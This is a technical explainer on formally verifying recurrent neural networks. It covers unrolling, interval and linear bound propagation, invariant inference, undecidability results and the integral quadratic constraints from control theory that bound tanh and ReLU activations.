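# Verifying recurrent neural networks with integral quadratic constraints

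## Recurrent networks as feedback loops, and what it means to verify one

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one element at a time (a word, a slice of audio, a sensor reading). At each step, it uses the same weights to update an internal vector, the hidden state, from its previous value and the current input. Engineers have used RNNs for speaker recognition, for translation and as controllers of physical machines. A good score on test data gives little assurance, especially for a controller, because it runs for as long as the machine is on and nobody can test every input it may receive. Verifying a network means trying to prove that it has a stated property for every input in a permitted set. Integral quadratic constraints, a tool from control theory, offer one way to do this for runs of any length.

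The network has two equations, one for the update and one for the output:

h(t) = φ(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b)

y(t) = C h(t) + d

Here x(t) is the input at step t, h(t) is the hidden state, with one entry per neuron, and y(t) is the output. Training fixes the matrices W, U and C and the vectors b and d. The activation function φ is a scalar nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. Common choices are tanh and ReLU, where ReLU(v) is the larger of 0 and v. The definition also includes a starting state h(0). In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) describes the same object as two ordinary network layers plus an initial vector, and calls it an Elman network to distinguish it from more elaborate designs such as long short-term memory (LSTM).

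One neuron is enough to see the behaviour. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use a single ReLU neuron with every weight equal to 1 and no bias, so that h(t) = ReLU(h(t−1) + x(t)) and the output equals the state. Starting from h(0) = 0, four inputs produce this run:

| Step t | Input x(t) | h(t−1) + x(t) | State h(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
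| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | −2 | 0 |

The neuron keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero. An input at the first step can still affect the output a thousand steps later, which is the main reason RNNs are harder to verify than networks without memory.

### What a verification query asks

Jacoby and colleagues write a query as a condition P on the inputs, the network N, a condition Q that describes a bad output, and a number of steps Tmax. Verifying the network means determining whether any run of that length satisfies both P and Q. Such a run is a counterexample, and if none exists, the network is safe in the sense of the query.

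Suppose every input to the neuron above lies between −3 and 3, the network runs for five steps, and an output of 16 or more counts as bad. Each step adds at most 3, so the output never exceeds 15 and no bad run exists. With a sixth step, however, six inputs of 3 give an output of 18. The proof for five steps therefore doesn't cover six, which is a problem when the number of steps isn't known in advance.

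The property to verify must be one that can be stated mathematically, such as that small changes to an input should not change the answer much, or that a signal should stay below a threshold. Bollig points out that nobody can define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could would hardly need the network. Four properties come up often for RNNs, and it is easy to mistake a proof of one for a proof of another.

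| Guarantee | Precise form |
|---|---|
| Safety bound | For every permitted input sequence, h(t) stays out of a given bad set |
| Stability without input | With x(t) = 0 at all times, h(t) tends to 0 from every starting state |
| Gain bound γ | From h(0) = 0, the sum over time of \|y(t)\|² is at most γ² times the sum of \|x(t)\|² |
| Perturbation bound γ | For two inputs x and x′ and the same start, the sum of \|y(t) − y′(t)\|² is at most γ² times the sum of \|x(t) − x′(t)\|² |

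Control engineers call the sum of a signal's squares over time its energy. The gain γ is the square root of the largest ratio of output energy to input energy. The definitions of stability and gain here follow *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which assumes a network that rests at zero when it receives no input, and so has no bias.

Small examples show that the four are distinct. A tanh network satisfies a safety bound whatever its weights are, because every entry of its state lies between −1 and 1, but it need not be stable. For example, if h(t) = tanh(2h(t−1) + x(t)) starts at 0.1 and receives no input, the state climbs to about 0.96 and stays there. Larger networks can behave worse. In *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks with Applications*, a dissertation on the continuous-time version, Knight (2008) notes that an RNN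 under constant input can have several resting points, cycle endlessly or behave chaotically.

Stability without input does not guarantee a finite gain either. With a weight of 1 instead of 2 in that example, the state falls to zero from any starting point, but so slowly that its square shrinks roughly like 1/t. The sum of 1/t is infinite, so a single pulse of input produces infinite output energy.

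The difference between a gain bound and a perturbation bound matters most for adversarial inputs, which someone has changed slightly to fool the network. Consider two ReLU neurons with no memory and the output y = 10·ReLU(x − 1) − 10·ReLU(x − 1.1). The output is 0 until x reaches 1, rises to 1 at x = 1.1, and stays there. It never exceeds 0.91 times the input, so the gain is small. But changing the input from 1 to 1.1 changes the output by ten times as much. Knight similarly warns that the stability results in that dissertation do not always guarantee that similar inputs lead to similar trajectories. A perturbation bound does imply a gain bound with the same γ if zero input gives zero output, as setting x′ = 0 shows.

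### Sound tests and complete tests

A test is sound if every network that passes it has the property, and complete if every network that has the property passes. A verification test can be incomplete, but it must be sound, because passing an unsound test doesn't prove that a network has the property. A sound test that rejects some networks that have the property is conservative, and most of the practical questions about the quadratic method concern how conservative it is.

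Conservatism usually enters through a relaxation, which replaces an exact description with a looser one that still contains every true behaviour and is easier to analyse. If the looser description contains no bad run, neither does the real network, but any bad run it does contain may be an artefact of the looseness. Grönqvist and Rantzer (2022) give a small example in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks*. The network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always returns its own input, so a change of 1 in the input moves the output by exactly 1. An analysis that uses only the fact that a ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1 cannot rule out both neurons having slope 1 at once, even though one is always off when the other is on. The best perturbation bound it can give is therefore 2, which is valid but twice as large as necessary.

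Could a cleverer test be both sound and complete? For a fixed number of steps and a ReLU network, yes, at a price that climbs steeply with the number of steps. For inputs of every length, no. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every ReLU network with a sigmoid output (an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1), whether some input string pushes the output to one half or beyond. The proof starts from probabilistic automata, machines that move at random among finitely many states with odds that depend on the letter they read. An RNN can imitate any such machine:

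- The hidden state holds the probability that the machine is in each of its states.
- The matrix W holds the transition probabilities. A bias of −1 switches off every neuron that does not belong to the current letter.
- The output layer compares the probability of acceptance with a threshold.

Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can decide whether a machine of this kind accepts some string with probability above a threshold, so none can decide it for RNNs. Testing longer and longer strings would eventually find a violation if there were one, but on a safe network the search would never end. Any method that always finishes and covers inputs of every length, including the quadratic method, must therefore fail to verify some safe networks.

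### The network as a feedback loop

The method begins by sorting the network into two boxes. Everything linear goes into one and the activation functions go into the other. Write s(t) for the stored state h(t−1), v(t) for the vector that enters the activation functions and z(t) for the vector that comes out, and take b and d to be zero. The linear box contains

s(t+1) = z(t),  v(t) = W s(t) + U x(t),  y(t) = C z(t),

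and the other box contains only

z(t) = φ(v(t)).

This form describes the same network in different notation. The signal v goes from the linear box to the activations and z comes back, so the two boxes form a loop, with the input x and the output y attached to the linear side. In the one-neuron example, the linear box is an adder and a one-step delay, and the second box is a single ReLU. A linear dynamical system in feedback with a static nonlinear function is called a Lur'e system (also spelled Lurye). In *Exponential Stability Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, Boczar, Lessard and colleagues (2017) describe the second box as whatever is "uncertain, unknown, nonlinear, or otherwise troublesome".

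Vahedi Noori and colleagues use a more general linear box, in which z(t) may also feed into v(t) within the same time step. Then v(t) appears on both sides of an equation, and one has to assume that the equation has exactly one solution. A loop with this property is called well-posed. The plain RNN doesn't need this assumption, because its feedback always passes through the delay.

Splitting the network this way helps because the linear box is easy to analyse. Its behaviour follows from its matrices, and control theory has had exact tools for it for decades. The difficulty is all in the other box, which has no memory and consists of n copies of one simple scalar function. We can replace that function with a few inequalities it satisfies, then check whether the loop is well behaved for every function that satisfies them. If it is, the result also holds for the network's actual function, such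 as tanh or ReLU. Grönqvist and Rantzer note that both the nonlinear parts and the property being verified must be expressed in quadratic form, which limits what we can verify. But the guarantees are global and hold even against an adversary who picks the input.

### Matrix inequalities that a computer can solve

Every symmetric matrix P defines a quadratic expression qᵀPq in the entries of the vector q. P is positive definite if this expression is positive for every nonzero q, or equivalently if all the eigenvalues of P are positive. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is positive definite because its expression equals q₁² + q₂² + (q₁ + q₂)². The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) is not, because its expression equals −2 at q = (1, −1). P is negative definite if qᵀPq is negative for every nonzero q.

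A linear matrix inequality (LMI) requires a symmetric matrix to be positive or negative definite, where the matrix's entries depend linearly on some unknown numbers. A semidefinite program (SDP) minimises a linear function of those unknowns subject to such requirements, though solvers usually allow zero eigenvalues. For example, an SDP can find the p and q with the smallest sum for which the matrix with rows (p, 1) and (1, q) has no negative eigenvalue. This requires pq ≥ 1 with p and q positive, so the answer is p = q = 1. The matrix is linear in p and q, but the region of allowed values has a curved edge, so LMIs can express constraints that ordinary linear inequalities cannot.

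Like ordinary linear inequalities, linear matrix inequalities have a convex set of solutions, so a solver cannot get stuck in a local optimum, and standard methods finish in polynomial time. In the analysis of an RNN, the network's weights are known, and the unknowns are the matrix P and the multipliers, which the solver chooses to weight the inequalities for the activation functions. When the solver succeeds, its output is a certificate that anyone can check without trusting the solver, by substituting the matrices into the inequality and checking the eigenvalues.

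### Eighty years of the same loop

Control theorists studied this loop long before anyone trained a recurrent network. In 1944 Lur'e and Postnikov asked when a linear system stays stable in feedback with a nonlinear component. LTH's *Absolute stability, dissipativity and IQCs* (2017), lecture slides from Lund University's engineering faculty, describes two false conjectures, by Aizerman in 1949 and Kalman in 1957, and Popov's solution in 1960. Aizerman and Kalman conjectured, in effect, that one could establish stability by replacing the nonlinear component with each straight line within its limits and checking the resulting linear systems.

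In 1968, Zames and Falb built on O'Shea's work to publish a stronger criterion for components whose slope stays within limits. Kharitenko (2026), in *Existence of Stable Lur'e Systems for Which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb Stability Test Fails*, notes that earlier tests for such components turned out to be special cases of this criterion. Megretski and Rantzer (1997), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, set out the general framework of integral quadratic constraints (IQCs), which are quadratic inequalities on whole signals, summed over time. An engineer describes each hard-to-analyze component by the IQCs it satisfies and combines them to obtain an LMI. Knight considers this modularity the main benefit because general-purpose software can assemble the analysis of a complicated system from descriptions of its parts.

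Around the same time, Steil and Ritter (1998) applied another classical stability test, the circle criterion, to RNNs in *Input-Output Stability of Recurrent Neural Networks with Delays using Circle Criteria*. Steil and Ritter (1999), in *Maximisation of stability ranges for recurrent neural networks subject to on-line adaptation*, then analysed networks whose weights drift while they run. Existing methods had to check every corner of the range of possible weights, at least 2ᴺ cases for N drifting weights. Steil and Ritter instead put the drift into the feedback box alongside the activations, applied Popov's theorem and expressed the resulting condition as a single LMI.

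Steil (2000), in *Local input-output stability of recurrent networks with time-varying weights*, tried the approach on a network of twenty fully connected tanh neurons trained to predict one coordinate of a chaotic system from the other two. The approach verified the network's stability only locally, for inputs small enough to keep it near its resting point. This network was also an easy case, because nineteen of the twenty neurons rested so far out on the flat part of tanh that they barely responded to changes in their input.

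Anderson, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Control Using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Recurrent Neural Networks*, went on to use IQCs during learning. They replaced the nonlinear and time-varying parts of a recurrent controller with IQCs, computed a range of weights for which the control loop was guaranteed to be stable, and trained the controller by reinforcement learning while maintaining that guarantee.

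### Copies of the update, or one inequality

One of two broad ways to reason about a run of T steps is to unroll it into a feed-forward network, with T copies of the update in sequence, and apply a verifier for ordinary networks. For a fixed T, the unrolled network computes exactly the same thing as the original, but it grows with every step and the guarantee doesn't extend past step T.

The alternative relies on every step performing the same computation. Suppose the single ReLU neuron has a recurrent weight of ½ instead of 1, so that h(t) = ReLU(½h(t−1) + x(t)), and the inputs still lie between −3 and 3. If the state is between 0 and 6 at some step, then at the next step it is at most ½·6 + 3 = 6. Since the state starts at 0, it stays between 0 and 6 at every step. With the original weight of 1, no fixed upper bound works, and Jacoby and colleagues use one that grows with time, 3t after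 t steps.

With many neurons, separate intervals poorly describe how the entries of the state move together. The quadratic method uses the expression hᵀPh instead, and the one-line check becomes a linear matrix inequality (LMI) that does not involve T but grows with the number of neurons n. P alone has about n²/2 unknown entries, and Knight puts the work per iteration for standard solvers on the order of n⁶, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the work by about 64.

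## Unrolling the network in time, and why cost and error grow

Over five steps, the one-neuron network of Jacoby and colleagues computes

h(1) = ReLU(x(1)),  h(2) = ReLU(h(1) + x(2)),  …,  h(5) = ReLU(h(4) + x(5)).

Unrolling the network like this gives a feed-forward network with five layers of one neuron each. The input x(1) enters at the first layer, and each later input enters one layer after the one before it. A verifier for feed-forward networks can now answer the earlier query by confirming that the output never exceeds 15 when the inputs are between −3 and 3.

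An RNN with n neurons and T steps unrolls into a network with nT neurons. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (2020), Zhang, Shinn and colleagues pointed out that the unrolled network is much deeper than a typical feed-forward network and that all its layers apply the same transformation. Standard verifiers don't use this repetition to offset the added depth, which increases computation time for exact verifiers and error for approximate ones.

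### What an exact answer costs

An exact verifier for a ReLU network has to work out which combinations of on and off neurons are possible. The five-step example has 2⁵ = 32 combinations, while ten neurons over 100 steps have 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Solvers can discard most combinations without checking each one, but Zhang and colleagues put the limit of two leading exact tools of the time, Reluplex and Marabou, at about a thousand neurons, which ten recurrent neurons reach after 100 steps.

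Verifying feed-forward ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in polynomial time, and such a method would also solve every other problem in the class NP. (NP-completeness alone does not prove that the time must grow exponentially.)

One might hope that very small networks escape this. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that narrow ones do not. Their state consists of four numbers between 0 and 1. Each step passes the state through the same ReLU network, which may have many layers but never more than four neurons in a layer, and no input arrives after the start. They ask whether some starting state in one box leads to a state in another box within T steps. The difficulty depends on how the query specifies T:

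| Limit on the number of steps | Length of a limit of 1,000 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Written in unary (one mark per step) | 1,000 marks | NP-complete |
| Written in binary | 10 digits | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | – | Undecidable |

The notation matters because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the query. In unary, the query is at least as long as the run, so unrolling lengthens the problem only moderately. In binary, a short query can ask about more steps than anyone could ever unroll. NEXP is the counterpart of NP for exponential time, and its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can answer every query, even if the starting box is a single known point. Bollig's undecidability proof needed a free choice of input string, whereas here there are no inputs to choose. (Stability is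 undecidable too, for some close relatives of these networks.)

The proof builds a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The network stores the machine's tape of 0s and 1s as a single base-4 fraction, writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The tape 011, for example, becomes the digits 133, which is 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 = 31/64. Numbers that begin with the digit 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those that begin with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. Because of the gap between these ranges, two ReLU neurons can read the first digit. The expression 4·ReLU(v − ½) − 4·ReLU(v − ¾) equals 0 on the lower range and 1 on the upper one. Multiplying v by 4 and subtracting the first digit then moves the tape along by one cell. In the example, this gives 4·31/64 − 1 = 15/16, which is the code for 11.

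Most points in a box do not encode any tape, but a verification query covers all of them. The fourth number in the state starts at 0, rises when the network reads an invalid digit, and never falls. If this number must be 0 in the target box, only genuine computations can reach the box.

Bournez and colleagues show that estimating the worst output to within any error below 1/4 is just as hard as the exact problem, at each of the three levels. Smooth activation functions don't make the problem much easier. For tanh networks with six neurons per layer and the limit in unary, it is still NP-complete, even with a tolerance that lets the verifier give either answer in borderline cases.

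These are worst-case results, and Bournez and colleagues say the results do not explain how solvers behave on trained networks. The construction also relies on repeatedly multiplying by 4, so that ever finer digits of the starting state affect the computation. A network whose steps never increase the distance between two states cannot do this. Bournez and colleagues believe such networks avoid the two harder levels of the table but have not proved it. If they are right, the networks easiest to certify as stable may also be easier to verify in other ways.

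### Intervals and the error they accumulate

An approximate verifier avoids the search by computing a region that contains every state the network can reach. The simplest region is a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Interval propagation updates the limits one step at a time. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limits of the neurons with positive weights and the lower limits of those with negative weights. It then applies the activation function to both limits. This takes about twice as much computation as running the network, and the computation per step doesn't grow with the length of the run. For the one-neuron network, it gives 0 to 3 after one step, 0 to 6 after two and 0 to 15 after five, which are the exact ranges.

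Boxes fail when the update rotates the state. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example with two neurons and no activation function:

h₁(t) = 0.6 h₁(t−1) + 0.6 h₂(t−1) + ½ x(t)

h₂(t) = −0.6 h₁(t−1) + 0.6 h₂(t−1) + ½ x(t)

The input x(t) lies between −ε and ε, and the state starts at zero. Each step turns the state by 45 degrees and multiplies its length by 0.6√2, or about 0.85, before adding the input. So the effect of any one input shrinks quickly.

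The interval calculation gives the opposite impression. If both neurons lie between −r and r, the region is a square. The update rotates this square by 45° and scales it by 0.85. Enclosing the result in an upright square then multiplies the width by √2, for a net factor of 0.85 × √2 ≈ 1.2. The half-width of the box therefore follows r(t) = 1.2 r(t−1) + ½ε, which gives r(t) = 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1).

Measuring the state by its ordinary (Euclidean) length avoids the problem, because rotation leaves length unchanged. The length after a step is at most 0.85 times the previous length plus 0.71ε, so it never exceeds about 4.7ε.

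| Step | Half-width of the interval box | Bound on the length of the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5ε | 0.7ε |
| 5 | 3.7ε | 2.6ε |
| 10 | 13ε | 3.8ε |
| 20 | 93ε | 4.5ε |
| 50 | about 22,700ε | 4.7ε |

An activation function with a limited range stops the box from growing forever, but the box can still become too wide to be useful. Xie and Alanwar constructed an LSTM with two hidden units in which the effect of a disturbance decays geometrically. Inputs between −ε and ε change its state by at most an amount proportional to ε. Yet for every positive ε, the interval box for the state eventually grows to a width of at least 0.94, even though the units can only take values between −1 and 1. Choosing a smaller ε only delays this, by a number of steps that grows like log(1/ε).

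Trained networks show the same effect. Xie and Alanwar trained small LSTM and GRU networks (the GRU is a simpler gated design) to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They then looked for the largest change to a single word's numerical representation at which each method could still prove that the classification would stay the same. When the word was 16 steps from the end, the largest change interval propagation could handle was typically about a ten-thousandth of that for the last word, or even less. From 128 steps on, it proved nothing. The interval calculation caused this decline, because on a typical review it multiplied small disturbances by between 1.2 and 2.3 at every word, even though they faded in the network itself.

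More detailed regions stay useful over more words. A zonotope is a symmetric shape with flat faces that can tilt along with the state. On most reviews, zonotopes described by up to 2,048 directions kept at least a tenth of their last-word tolerance as far back as 128 words for the GRU and 512 for the LSTM. At 1,024 words, they did so on none of the GRU's reviews and on 14% to 58.5% of the LSTM's, depending on the training run. Xie and Alanwar had predicted that they would do so on 80%.

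### Recurrences that intervals follow exactly

The error in the rotating example comes from a missed cancellation. After two steps, the true effect of h₁ on itself is 0.6·0.6 − 0.6·0.6 = 0, but interval propagation takes the worst case at each step separately, so it adds the two terms and gets 0.72. Xie and Alanwar show that for a linear update whose inputs vary independently within a box, boxes remain exact over time if and only if no such cancellation affects the result.

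Two common kinds of update satisfy this condition. In one, each neuron depends only on its own past, so nothing cancels. In the other, all the recurrent weights are zero or positive, so raising one neuron's value never lowers the others later, and the largest values can all occur together. The one-neuron ReLU network has a positive weight, which is why its interval bound of 15 was exact.

Several recent sequence models fall into the first group. Mamba and minGRU multiply each entry of the state at each step by its own factor between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the input. Intervals still lose precision in computing those factors, but the recurrence adds no further loss. Xie and Alanwar compared the interval bound on the output with a direct estimate of the network's sensitivity. For their trained models, the bound was about 500 to 178,000 times as large as the estimate, but this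 ratio hardly changed when they lengthened the preceding text from 256 to 4,096 words.

This makes narrow guarantees possible for text of unlimited length. Xie and Alanwar placed a repeated passage of neutral text before each review and sought one certificate that covered any number of repetitions. With ordinary training, they could certify at most 0.5% of the reviews, even against tiny perturbations. When they included the bound in training minGRU-type models and limited how long the models could retain information, they certified 72% of reviews against synonym substitutions, with an accuracy of 84%. But after 4,096 neutral words, these models retained no detectable information about the review. Neither of the two conditions holds for a plain RNN, whose recurrent weights usually have mixed signs and link every neuron to every other.

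### Linear bounds and their refinement

Linear-bound verifiers limit each neuron's value by a weighted sum of the inputs instead of by a fixed number, which preserves cancellations. They do so by replacing each activation function with two straight lines, one above its graph and one below. For a ReLU whose argument v lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, a common choice is

s·v ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ s·(v − l),  where s = u/(u − l).

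If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is a straight line over the whole range and no error arises. To bound an output from above, the verifier starts at the last step and replaces each activation with its upper line where the activation's coefficient is positive and its lower line where it is negative. This leaves a weighted sum of the previous state and the current input. The verifier then does the same for the previous state, and so on back to the first step, until only a weighted sum of the inputs remains. The largest value of this sum over the permitted perturbations is easy to find. The rotating example has no activation functions, so this procedure handles it without error.

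With activation functions, errors do build up. In the one-neuron network, the first ReLU receives a value between −3 and 3, so s = ½ and the two lines are 1.5 apart. The lower line allows h(1) to be as low as −1.5, although a ReLU's output is never negative. The computed range for the second ReLU's input is therefore −4.5 to 6, while the true range is −3 to 6, and its lines are 2.6 apart. At the third step they are 3.4 apart. A verifier could fix this here by adding the constraint that no state is negative, but there is no such easy fix with many neurons and weights of both signs.

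*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the method through several tools. POPQORN brought linear bounds to RNNs in 2019, but the bounds were often loose and the networks had to be small. In 2021, Cert-RNN used tighter lines for tanh and similar functions, and Prover computed its bounds by linear programming. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) applies a semidefinite program to the unrolled network instead.

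LSTMs pose an extra difficulty because they multiply one activation by another, as in σ(x)·tanh(y), where σ is the sigmoid function. The graph of such a product is a curved surface, which the verifier has to enclose between two planes. Prover chooses each plane separately by minimising its distance from the surface at sampled points, then shifts it if it cuts through the surface. DeepPrism, a tool by Lin and colleagues, chooses both planes together to keep the volume and surface area of the solid between them small.

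Lin and colleagues compared it with Prover and with RNN-Guard, a tool from 2023, on LSTMs that read images of handwritten digits as short sequences of frames. With 32 hidden units per layer and a perturbation of 0.012, the verification accuracy in per cent was:

| Frames | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 2 | 25 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
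| 7 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

The better planes help a lot, but DeepPrism still lost 30 points when three frames were added. On spoken commands it barely improved on Prover, with 46% against 44% for the quietest noise and 3% for both at the loudest. DeepPrism can also divide the area under the surface into smaller pieces and combine the planes from each. For the two-layer network at a perturbation of 0.020, two triangular pieces gave 18%, while sixteen rectangles gave 64% and took almost three times as long.

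Another remedy is to split a neuron's range at zero and treat the two halves as separate cases. In the one-neuron network, h(1) = x(1) if x(1) is positive, and h(1) = 0 if it is negative. Neither case needs an approximation, so the lower bound on the second ReLU's input returns from −4.5 to the correct −3. But each split can double the number of cases, and splitting every neuron at every step would bring back the exponential search.

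Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, therefore split only a few neurons. They estimate how much each hidden value contributes to the network's answer, keep the five highest-scoring neurons whose range crosses zero, and start with those at the earliest steps, because an error there passes through every later step. They tested this on 50 small colour images that plain RNNs read as sequences, increasing the perturbation in steps of 0.001 until POPQORN-style bounds failed. They then counted how many of the failures splitting could reverse. For networks with 64 hidden neurons, all 50 images eventually failed, and splitting recovered the following numbers:

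| Steps | ReLU network | tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 30 |
| 12 | 26 | 15 |
| 24 | 12 | 11 |
| 32 | 12 | 4 |

The test is lenient, since a recovered image may have gained only one increment of 0.001. The benefit still falls as the sequence grows, because a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the total error. On pen strokes of 45 steps, splitting recovered 3 of 50 for the ReLU network of the same size and 6 of 50 for the tanh network.

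Computing time grows as well. Xie and Alanwar also ran CROWN, a linear-bound verifier for general networks, on the film-review networks. For a word 64 steps from the end, intervals proved nothing, but the tolerance CROWN verified was at least a tenth of what it verified for the last word on every review they tried. Each bound took between 160 and 181 seconds.

### Invariants in place of copies

An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every update preserves, like the earlier limit of 6 for the neuron with a recurrent weight of ½. Jacoby and colleagues check an invariant with two queries to an ordinary feed-forward verifier. They cut the recurrent connection, treat the stored state as an extra input, and add the time t as another. For the one-neuron network, the invariant is that the stored state at step t is at most 3(t−1). One query checks that an update preserves the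 invariant, and the other checks that the invariant rules out an output of 16 or more for t up to 5. Both queries use a network with only one more neuron than the original, regardless of the number of steps.

Someone still has to find the invariant, and no algorithm can do this in general. Jacoby and colleagues consider only limits of the form α(t−1), which grow linearly with time, and search for a suitable α. A value is too small if an update breaks the limit, and too large if the limit holds but doesn't exclude the bad output. For a single neuron, binary search is enough.

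The search is harder when a layer has several neurons, because each neuron's limit depends on the others. In one example from Jacoby and colleagues, the first neuron computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − x), with x between −3 and 3. If h₁ is at most 8(t−1) and h₂ is always 0, the new value is at most 3 + 8(t−1), which is below the required 8t. But h₂ can be positive. Allowing it to reach 2(t−1) raises the upper bound to 3 + 10(t−1), which exceeds 8t from the fourth step on, so the limit for h₁ has to change as well. Jacoby and colleagues therefore use an optimiser to choose the limits for a whole layer together.

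The experiments used six networks that identify a speaker from a voice sample. Each had about 220 neurons, but only two to eight memory units in each recurrent layer. Each query checked whether changing every input value by up to 0.01 at each step could make the runner-up speaker score higher than the network's original choice, over runs of 2 to 20 steps. The method proved 1,919 of the 2,850 queries safe (67%), with a median time of about five seconds. The other 931 were inconclusive, meaning either the network was vulnerable or the invariant was too weak.

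On a smaller network, Jacoby and colleagues compared their method with RNSVerify, a tool based on unrolling. For a run of 180 steps, their method finished in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours. Invariants removed most of the extra computing time that long runs need, but some of the loss of precision remained, and the method proved fewer queries for longer runs. This is because its limits on the neurons' values keep growing with time, while the actual values usually do not.

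Zhang and colleagues used invariants of a different shape. Their network imitates a subject in a psychological experiment who watches moving dots and then reports whether they drifted left or right. A run has 110 steps but only three phases: waiting, watching and responding. They wanted to prove, for example, that the network answers correctly whenever all the evidence points clearly one way, and that a single contrary signal cannot change its answer. They represented the reachable states as polytopes, which are regions with flat faces, and computed these exactly until there were too many, then approximately. Within a phase, they looked for a region that the state cannot leave once inside, and they refined the approximation where it was too coarse. This works because the network is small and, unlike most RNNs, stays in each phase for a long time.

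A region that is too large can also raise false alarms. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that separate limits for each neuron admit hidden states that no actual history could produce. They study controllers trained by trial and error, and prove that computing exactly what share of the feasible hidden states leads to an unwanted action is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any problem in NP. They instead estimate the share, with a stated margin of error, by sampling histories that the trained controller generates. An engineer can use this estimate to judge how often a failure is likely, but not to rule out a rare failure that an adversary might seek out.

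A proof that covers every input therefore needs a region that fits the dynamics and that the solver can find. In the rotating example, a disc fits. If the length of the state is at most 4.67ε at one step, then at the next it is at most 0.849 · 4.67ε + 0.707ε, which is again 4.67ε. A single quadratic inequality, h₁² + h₂² ≤ (4.67ε)², describes this disc.

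## Replacing the activation function by quadratic inequalities

The rotating example has no activation functions, so matrix algebra alone shows that each step keeps the state inside the disc. If the network uses tanh or ReLU, the same algebra works once quadratic inequalities replace the activation function φ. A quadratic constraint (QC) is a quadratic inequality that every pair (v, z) with z = φ(v) satisfies. Other pairs usually satisfy it too, so the constraint is a relaxation. A good constraint excludes as many pairs with z ≠ φ(v) as possible.

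### Two lines and a product

The graph of tanh lies between the horizontal axis and the line z = v. In general, a function is sector-bounded, with sector [α, β], if its graph lies between the lines z = αv and z = βv. To the right of the origin, z − αv and βv − z are then both zero or positive. To the left, the steeper line is the lower one, so both differences are zero or negative. Either way, their product is never negative:

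(φ(v) − αv)(βv − φ(v)) ≥ 0

*Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition for recurrent controllers. Both tanh and ReLU lie in the sector [0, 1], for which the inequality reduces to z(v − z) ≥ 0. At v = 1, the inequality allows every z from 0 to 1, while tanh(1) is about 0.76.

Multiplying out the product and doubling it gives

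−2αβ v² + 2(α + β) vz − 2z² ≥ 0.

The left side is qᵀMq, where q = (v, z) and M has rows (−2αβ, α + β) and (α + β, −2). For the sector [0, 1], the rows are (0, 1) and (1, −2), and the matrix is neither positive nor negative definite. In *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) point out that every useful constraint needs such a matrix, since a positive definite one would allow every pair (v, z).

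The sector compares each point of the graph with the origin. To compare two runs of a network, we need to compare two arbitrary points of the graph, (v, z) and (v′, z′). A function is slope-restricted if the chord between any two such points has a slope between α and β. The same argument about signs, applied to the differences, gives

((z − z′) − α(v − v′)) (β(v − v′) − (z − z′)) ≥ 0,

with the same matrix M as before. Both tanh and ReLU have slopes in [0, 1].

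If φ(0) = 0, setting v′ = 0 turns the slope inequality into the sector inequality. The sector inequality doesn't imply the slope inequality with the same bounds, since the earlier memoryless example has the sector [0, 0.91] but a slope of 10 between x = 1 and x = 1.1. The condition φ(0) = 0 is also necessary. The slopes of the sigmoid function lie between 0 and ¼, but its graph crosses the vertical axis at ½, so no pair of lines through the origin encloses it.

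### Tighter limits on a bounded range

The ratio tanh(v)/v is close to 1 near the origin and falls towards 0 far from it, so [0, 1] is the smallest sector that holds for every v. If v stays between −2 and 2, the ratio is at least tanh(2)/2 ≈ 0.482, so the sector shrinks to [0.482, 1]. The slope of tanh, 1 − tanh²(v), lies between about 0.071 and 1 on the same range.

Splitting the function into a straight line through the middle of the sector and a remainder shows the size of the improvement. The sector [0, 1] means that tanh(v) is 0.5v with an error of at most 0.5|v|. On [−2, 2], it is 0.741v with an error of at most 0.259|v|. A step of Gu and colleagues' method moves the line into the linear box. The other box then contains only the remainder, and its uncertainty on [−2, 2] is about half of what the sector [0, 1] gives.

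Most of the remaining slack is on the upper side. At v = 2, the local sector allows any z from 0.964 to 2, although tanh never exceeds 1. A range that excludes zero gives tighter limits on both sides. On [1, 2], for example, the sector is [0.482, 0.762].

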